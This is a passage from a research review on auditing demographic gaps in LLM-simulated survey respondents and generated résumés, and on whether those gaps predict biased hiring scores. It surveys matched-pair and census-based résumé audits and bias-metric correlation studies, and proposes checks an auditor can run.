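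D'Ecclesiis and colleagues also found that predictions from ordinary statistical models fitted to the real answers varied much less than the answers themselves. A predictor that gives everyone with the same profile the same best guess leaves out the differences between them. Low variety is therefore not unique to language models, and it can occur even when the group averages are accurate.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found a similar split in a preregistered test on 22 questions. The simulated and real averages had a rank correlation of 0.71, but the simulated answers varied less, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10 for the real ones. The full distributions differed significantly for 20 of the questions. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that a few demographic facts in the prompt were often enough to approximate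 a group's answers, and that adding details from unrelated data could make the match worse.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on economic games and personality surveys. The general-purpose models tended to predict the average person well but still to underestimate how much people differ.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tested even newer models on 15 social science studies. The average error in the size of experimental effects, measured by Cohen's *d*, was 0.80 for the open model Qwen3.6-35B and between 1.25 and 3.90 for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each of those three also gave the same answer every time in one pair of experimental conditions. As with Keough's simulated patients, answers that vary too little could inflate *d* even if the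 averages were right. But these three models' answer distributions were also further from the human ones than Qwen's. A version of Qwen trained on human behaviour did better than all four.

### Checks an auditor can run

The most direct check is to measure the same gap with both stories and direct questions. The auditor takes a sample of survey rows, requests stories about the people they describe, and separately asks what percentage of people with each combination of characteristics use marijuana. If the stories and the stated percentages give similar gaps, the result probably doesn't depend on the request for a story. If they disagree, the auditor should report both and describe the story gap as a property of the stories. When a closed model's token probabilities aren't available, the auditor has to estimate each rate in the multiple-choice version from repeated calls, and 100 calls leave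 a margin of error of up to 10 points.

Known-answer questions help to explain a disagreement. To test sampling, the auditor can state a rate in the prompt, for example that 30% of the people in question use marijuana, and count the users in 1,000 stories. A faithful sampler would almost always write between 27% and 33%. To test knowledge, the auditor can ask for rates that a good survey has already measured. These should include some calculated from the survey's raw data, because a model may have seen published tables in training. (Plečko and colleagues' models did well on arrests, degrees and occupations, for which such tables exist, although a test for memorised questions found no sign of it.)

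| Samples a rate given in the prompt | States survey rates correctly | Likely source of a wrong gap in the stories |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The request for a story |
| Yes | No | Wrong or missing knowledge |
| No | Yes | Faulty sampling, such as modal generation |
| No | No | Either or both |

The next check is to paraphrase the prompt. In the GPT-4o test, the order of the answers, the wording of the question and the position of the persona varied from call to call. This cut the distance to real opinions from 0.46 to 0.36, while changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. The gap between Democrats and Republicans had the right sign on 76% of the 25 questions, up from 64%, a difference of only three questions.

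In Qwen3-8B, the varied prompts also brought the pooled answers closer to the percentages the model stated, cutting the distance from 0.507 to 0.291. The answers ended up further from an even split, at 0.360, so the change didn't just make them more random. When paraphrasing the prompts brings the results of two methods closer like this, an auditor has better reason to say that both reflect something the model learned.

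Repeating an identical prompt is a much weaker test. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), repeated runs gave almost the same distribution each time, but for most models that distribution was far from the human one.

Finally, the auditor should generate the stories and ask for the percentages again with a later version of the model. If the story gap changes and the stated gap doesn't, the developer has probably changed how the model writes characters, not what it knows about people. If both change, new training data could be responsible. A gap that appears in both forms and in both versions is the most likely to reflect something the model has learned about society, although two versions trained on much the same text can share a mistake.

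## Testing whether generated gaps predict unequal treatment

A gap between generated groups can reflect something a model has learned about society without showing how the model will treat people. When a model generates a fictional woman, it also generates her age, degree and experience, but when it assesses a real woman's job application, those details are already there.

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) calls a stereotyped or demeaning depiction of a group a *representational* harm, and an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, such as jobs and loans, an *allocational* harm. A generated population is direct evidence about depiction only. A model can invent poorer lives for women than for men and still give equal scores to applicants who differ only by sex, perhaps because its developers trained it to avoid discrimination in decisions, where the issue is obvious, without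 changing how it writes stories. A model could also invent equal lives for both sexes and still score an application lower because it has a woman's name on it.

### One model that writes and scores résumés

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, tested both tasks in the same model. In June 2024 they had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write résumés for 54 occupations under 16 female and 16 male names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. Each résumé had to include a date of birth, a graduation date, the years of relevant experience and a list of skills. The model wrote 20 résumés for each combination of name and occupation, 34,560 in total. It also wrote two smaller sets from prompts that gave no name.

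Applicants given female names were 1.6 years younger on average, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of experience. US census figures show no systematic age difference between working women and men, so the age gap misrepresents the workforce. The paper has no such benchmark for experience.

The size of these gaps is less certain than the number of résumés suggests. The evidence about gender comes from only 32 names. Each name belongs to one gender and the regression controls for both, so the result depends on how the regression handles names. But the direction of the gaps has independent support, because the men were 1.3 years older when ChatGPT chose the name and gender itself.

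ChatGPT then rated each résumé from 1 to 100 for its quality and fit with the job. The main scoring analysis covers 39,560 résumés from all three sets, 400 fewer than the design implies. Scores rose by about 0.04 points per year of age, and the rise was 0.04 points per year steeper for men than for women. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men.

Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* reported that the bot ranked female applicants as less qualified than male ones. The paper makes a narrower claim about how scores change with age and gives no average gap between women and men. The effects are small. At 0.04 points per year, an age gap of 1.6 years corresponds to about 0.06 points out of 100. Between the ages of 25 and 65, the steeper slope for men shifts the gap between the sexes by 1.6 points. That could still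 matter if an employer interviews only the top few applicants and the scores are close together.

### Separating the writing from the scoring

The steeper slope for men could mean that ChatGPT scored older men more generously than older women with equally good résumés, or that it wrote better résumés for older men, which would have scored higher even if names were ignored. The regression held occupation and name constant, but not experience, education or skills, so its results fit either explanation.

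An auditor could separate them by swapping the names on the finished résumés and scoring every résumé under both. The scores in this example are invented:

| Résumé written for | Score under a woman's name | Score under a man's name |
|---|---|---|
| A woman | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| A man | 91.0 | 91.4 |

Without the swap, the auditor would see only 90.0 and 91.4, a gap of 1.4 points. In the full table, the score rises by 1.0 point from the top row to the bottom under either name, so 1.0 point of the gap comes from the writing. The other 0.4 points come from the scoring, and only this part would affect a real applicant who wrote her own résumé.

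### Audits that hold the résumé fixed

Matched-pair tests measure only the scoring part. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, each of 14 models decided whether to call back the candidates in 24,024 pairs, where one candidate had a Black name and the other a White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The other 13 models, all released in 2024 or later, either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

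Gender followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other twelve models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. The paper suggests that changes in post-training reversed the bias. This is plausible, but the evidence for the earlier bias comes from a single model.

*FAIRE* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini, the model in the résumé experiment, also favoured women in a fixed-résumé test, giving female candidates a better average rank than male ones. An auditor predicting the model's treatment of women from the résumés it writes would probably have expected the opposite. The two studies used different jobs and prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which used Japanese résumés, female names also scored slightly higher across five models, though the difference was not significant for Llama 3.3 70B.

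Other studies find a gap in one kind of output and not in another. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, asked GPT-5 to suggest jobs for 24 simulated Italian graduates. The job titles and industries didn't differ significantly by gender, but GPT-5 more often described women as emotional and empathetic, and men as strategic and analytical. With only 24 profiles, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in the jobs. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found the reverse in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which showed bias when making a decision but not when summarising a text.

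### Résumés built from census data

Matched pairs show how a name changes a model's output, but they don't show the gap a realistic pool of applicants would face, because real applicants also differ in education and experience. For *PopResume*, Yu and colleagues built 60,884 résumés in five occupations from US statistics. They took each person's gender, race, age, state and education from census data, years of experience from a long-running household survey, and a name typical of the person's gender, age and race from official records. They then turned each profile into a résumé using fixed rules rather than a language model, which could have added other differences.

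Seven models scored the résumés. Three read them only as text, three only as images, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read them both ways. The results cover 120 combinations of model, occupation, format and protected attribute. In 53 of them, disparities arose both through qualifications and through names or addresses. In six, the direct and indirect effects were both significant but offset each other, so the total effect was not significant. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

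Yu and colleagues also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé stated neither gender nor race. They conclude that the models inferred these attributes from details such as names. But by their definitions, an effect through names is indirect. When a résumé states neither attribute, gender and race can affect its score only through its other contents, so an analysis that recorded all of those contents would find no direct effect. The analysis merged variables with many categories into broader groups to keep its estimates stable, and it may therefore have counted some of the influence of names as a direct effect. The 49 cases are good evidence that scores depend on signs of gender or race, but weaker evidence about which signs.

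*PopResume* tests only how models score résumés. An auditor could extend it by having the same model write résumés for the same occupations, then score both these and the originals. If the score gap between demographic groups were larger among the generated résumés, the excess would come from the backgrounds the model had invented.

### Predicting an outcome and deciding it

The benchmark by Bhargava and colleagues comes closer to comparing description with decision in the same model, because it asks both who is *likely* to succeed and who *should*. When the six models predicted different outcomes for two equally qualified candidates, they usually predicted that the privileged one would do better. But a model can describe a disparity without acting on it, since equal verdicts were, averaged over the models, 68 percentage points more common under "should" than under "likely" in customer service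 and 58 points more common in criminal justice.

In hiring, the average difference was zero, and in housing it was −7 points. The "should" prompts in these two areas included an instruction to select one candidate, which discouraged equal verdicts. Forcing a choice is also a problem for audits because all six models favoured whichever candidate came first. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in hiring, this preference measured 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1. Averaged over both orders, its preference between groups was only 0.11, in favour of the marginalised candidate. The model had appeared to favour privileged candidates in the main test because that test always listed them first.

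The benchmark doesn't test generation, because the six models judge candidates that another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025), one model both writes personas and makes decisions, but it decides *as* the persona. The results therefore show how the model predicts members of a group would behave, not how it would treat them. Of these studies, only the one by Guilbeault and colleagues has a model generate people and then judge them, but it doesn't include the name swap.

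### Do bias scores correlate across tasks?

Researchers have long hoped that a simple test could predict bias in practical use. Early tests measured associations in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found that a common test of this kind did not predict bias in applications built on the embeddings.

Later work found that the correlation depends on how closely the two tests match. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with the same words in both tests. The correlation became moderate to high when the task was working out whom a pronoun refers to, but stayed near zero when the task was detecting hate speech. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation disappeared when the two measures came from different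 datasets.

The most relevant study for generated populations is *Bias in Language Models*, by Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024). They compared what they call "trick tests", such as whether "he" or "she" is more likely to follow "accountant is", with three realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, personas of product users and exercises for people learning English. They used the same three formulas to measure links between gender and occupation in all the tests.

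Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on every trick test, but in only two of the nine combinations of formula and writing task. Random guessing would have picked the least biased size in three of the nine, on average. Results also agreed little across writing tasks, so the share of women among generated personas was a poor guide even to the share in bedtime stories. The whole study covered only seven models, so it could have missed a moderate correlation.

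Some evidence suggests that bias in one task predicts bias in another. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), each extra point on a word-association test multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.68. The link was clearest when the model compared two candidates instead of judging each alone. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias in six models, compared scores for the same prompts across tasks. Scores from simple text completion had a rank correlation of 0.61 with scores when the models reasoned first, but only 0.34 with scores when they acted as agents. About 38% of the prompts with a large bias in the agent task had produced few violent completions, so testing completion alone would have missed them.

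Low correlations can partly reflect noisy measurement. If the reliability of a score is the share of its variation that isn't noise, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and both scores have a reliability of 0.5, an auditor would observe a correlation of only 0.4. The auditor can measure each test's reliability by repeating the test.

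Even a gap in scores may not predict who gets the job. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) found that common measures based on average scores did not reliably capture disparities in who was selected. Suppose two groups have normally distributed scores with averages of 80 and standard deviations of 4 and 6, and an employer interviews everyone who scores above 90. The gap between the average scores is zero, but 0.6% of the first group and 4.8% of the second get an interview.

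These studies support using one test to predict another only when the two are very similar, and writing a story about an invented nurse has little in common with shortlisting real nurses. None of the studies correlates generated gaps with hiring decisions. An auditor could do this by measuring generated gaps and gaps in fixed-résumé scores in the same model for about 50 occupations, then checking whether the occupations with the largest generated gaps also have the largest score gaps.

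### When a model writes a real person's résumé

Writing and scoring are no longer separate when real applicants use a chatbot to write their résumés. Anything the model adds because of an applicant's name becomes part of a real application, and removing the name afterwards may not remove those additions.

Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) tested this in German in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*. They combined 30 anonymous profiles of real job seekers with 40 names, which gave 1,200 résumés per model. They deleted the names and contact details, replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms, and trained a simple word-based classifier to guess the gender of the original name. Given one résumé written for a man and one for a woman, the classifier correctly identified which was which 90% of the time for GPT-4o mini and 91.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It did little better than chance at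 telling résumés written for German names from those written for Turkish names.

The strongest clue to an applicant's gender was the neutral word *Fachkraft* (specialist), which the models tended to use for women. GPT-4o mini more often used the gendered equivalent, *Fachmann*, for men. Merging *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* into one form didn't remove the clue, because that form still pointed to a man. Leininger and colleagues caution that being able to recover gender from the text doesn't prove discrimination, since a screening system might ignore the clue. They suggest that applicants leave their names out of the prompt.

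*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found that such clues did affect decisions. The study added languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering to 100 anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore, creating 4,000 versions with identical qualifications. Eighteen models could infer ethnicity and gender from these details with high accuracy, and they tended to favour details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Most recent matched-pair tests, by contrast, found a preference for women's names. The details were deliberate stereotypes, such as building computers for men and baking for women, so the effects may be smaller for ordinary résumés. Neither study tested whether clues in model-written text affect a model's decisions, but together they show how a generated gap could lead to unequal treatment of real applicants.

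### Harm without a decision

Generated people can also do harm when no model evaluates anyone, because users employ them directly, for example to test software. Suppose a company tests its screening tool on generated applicants, and the men average 10.9 years of experience and the women 10, with a standard deviation of 4 in both groups. If the tool accepts anyone with at least ten years, it will pass 59% of the men and 50% of the women. The company might blame the tool for a difference that the generator introduced. A generator that erased a real difference would be worse, since the test would miss a disparity that real applicants would face.

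Training data can pass a generated gap on to another system. A screening model trained on résumés like ChatGPT's would learn to associate women in a given job with being younger and less experienced, and could apply that association to real applicants whose files are unclear.

Product designers use personas to decide whose needs to consider. Lum and colleagues warn that biased personas could lead to products that serve some groups worse than others. They raise a similar concern about bedtime stories and language exercises, which may influence what children and newcomers to a country think is normal. Medical teaching cases carry the same risk if nearly every generated patient with a disease belongs to one group.

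Direct evidence that such depictions change beliefs is limited. Guilbeault and colleagues also had people search Google for pictures of occupations and then estimate the average age of workers in each. For the same occupation, participants who had chosen a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who had chosen a picture of a man. The participants picked the images themselves, so their existing beliefs may explain part of the difference. Generated text may also have a weaker effect than photographs. An audit of teaching cases could test for an effect by randomly assigning students to read balanced or unbalanced sets, then asking them who usually has the disease or holds the job.
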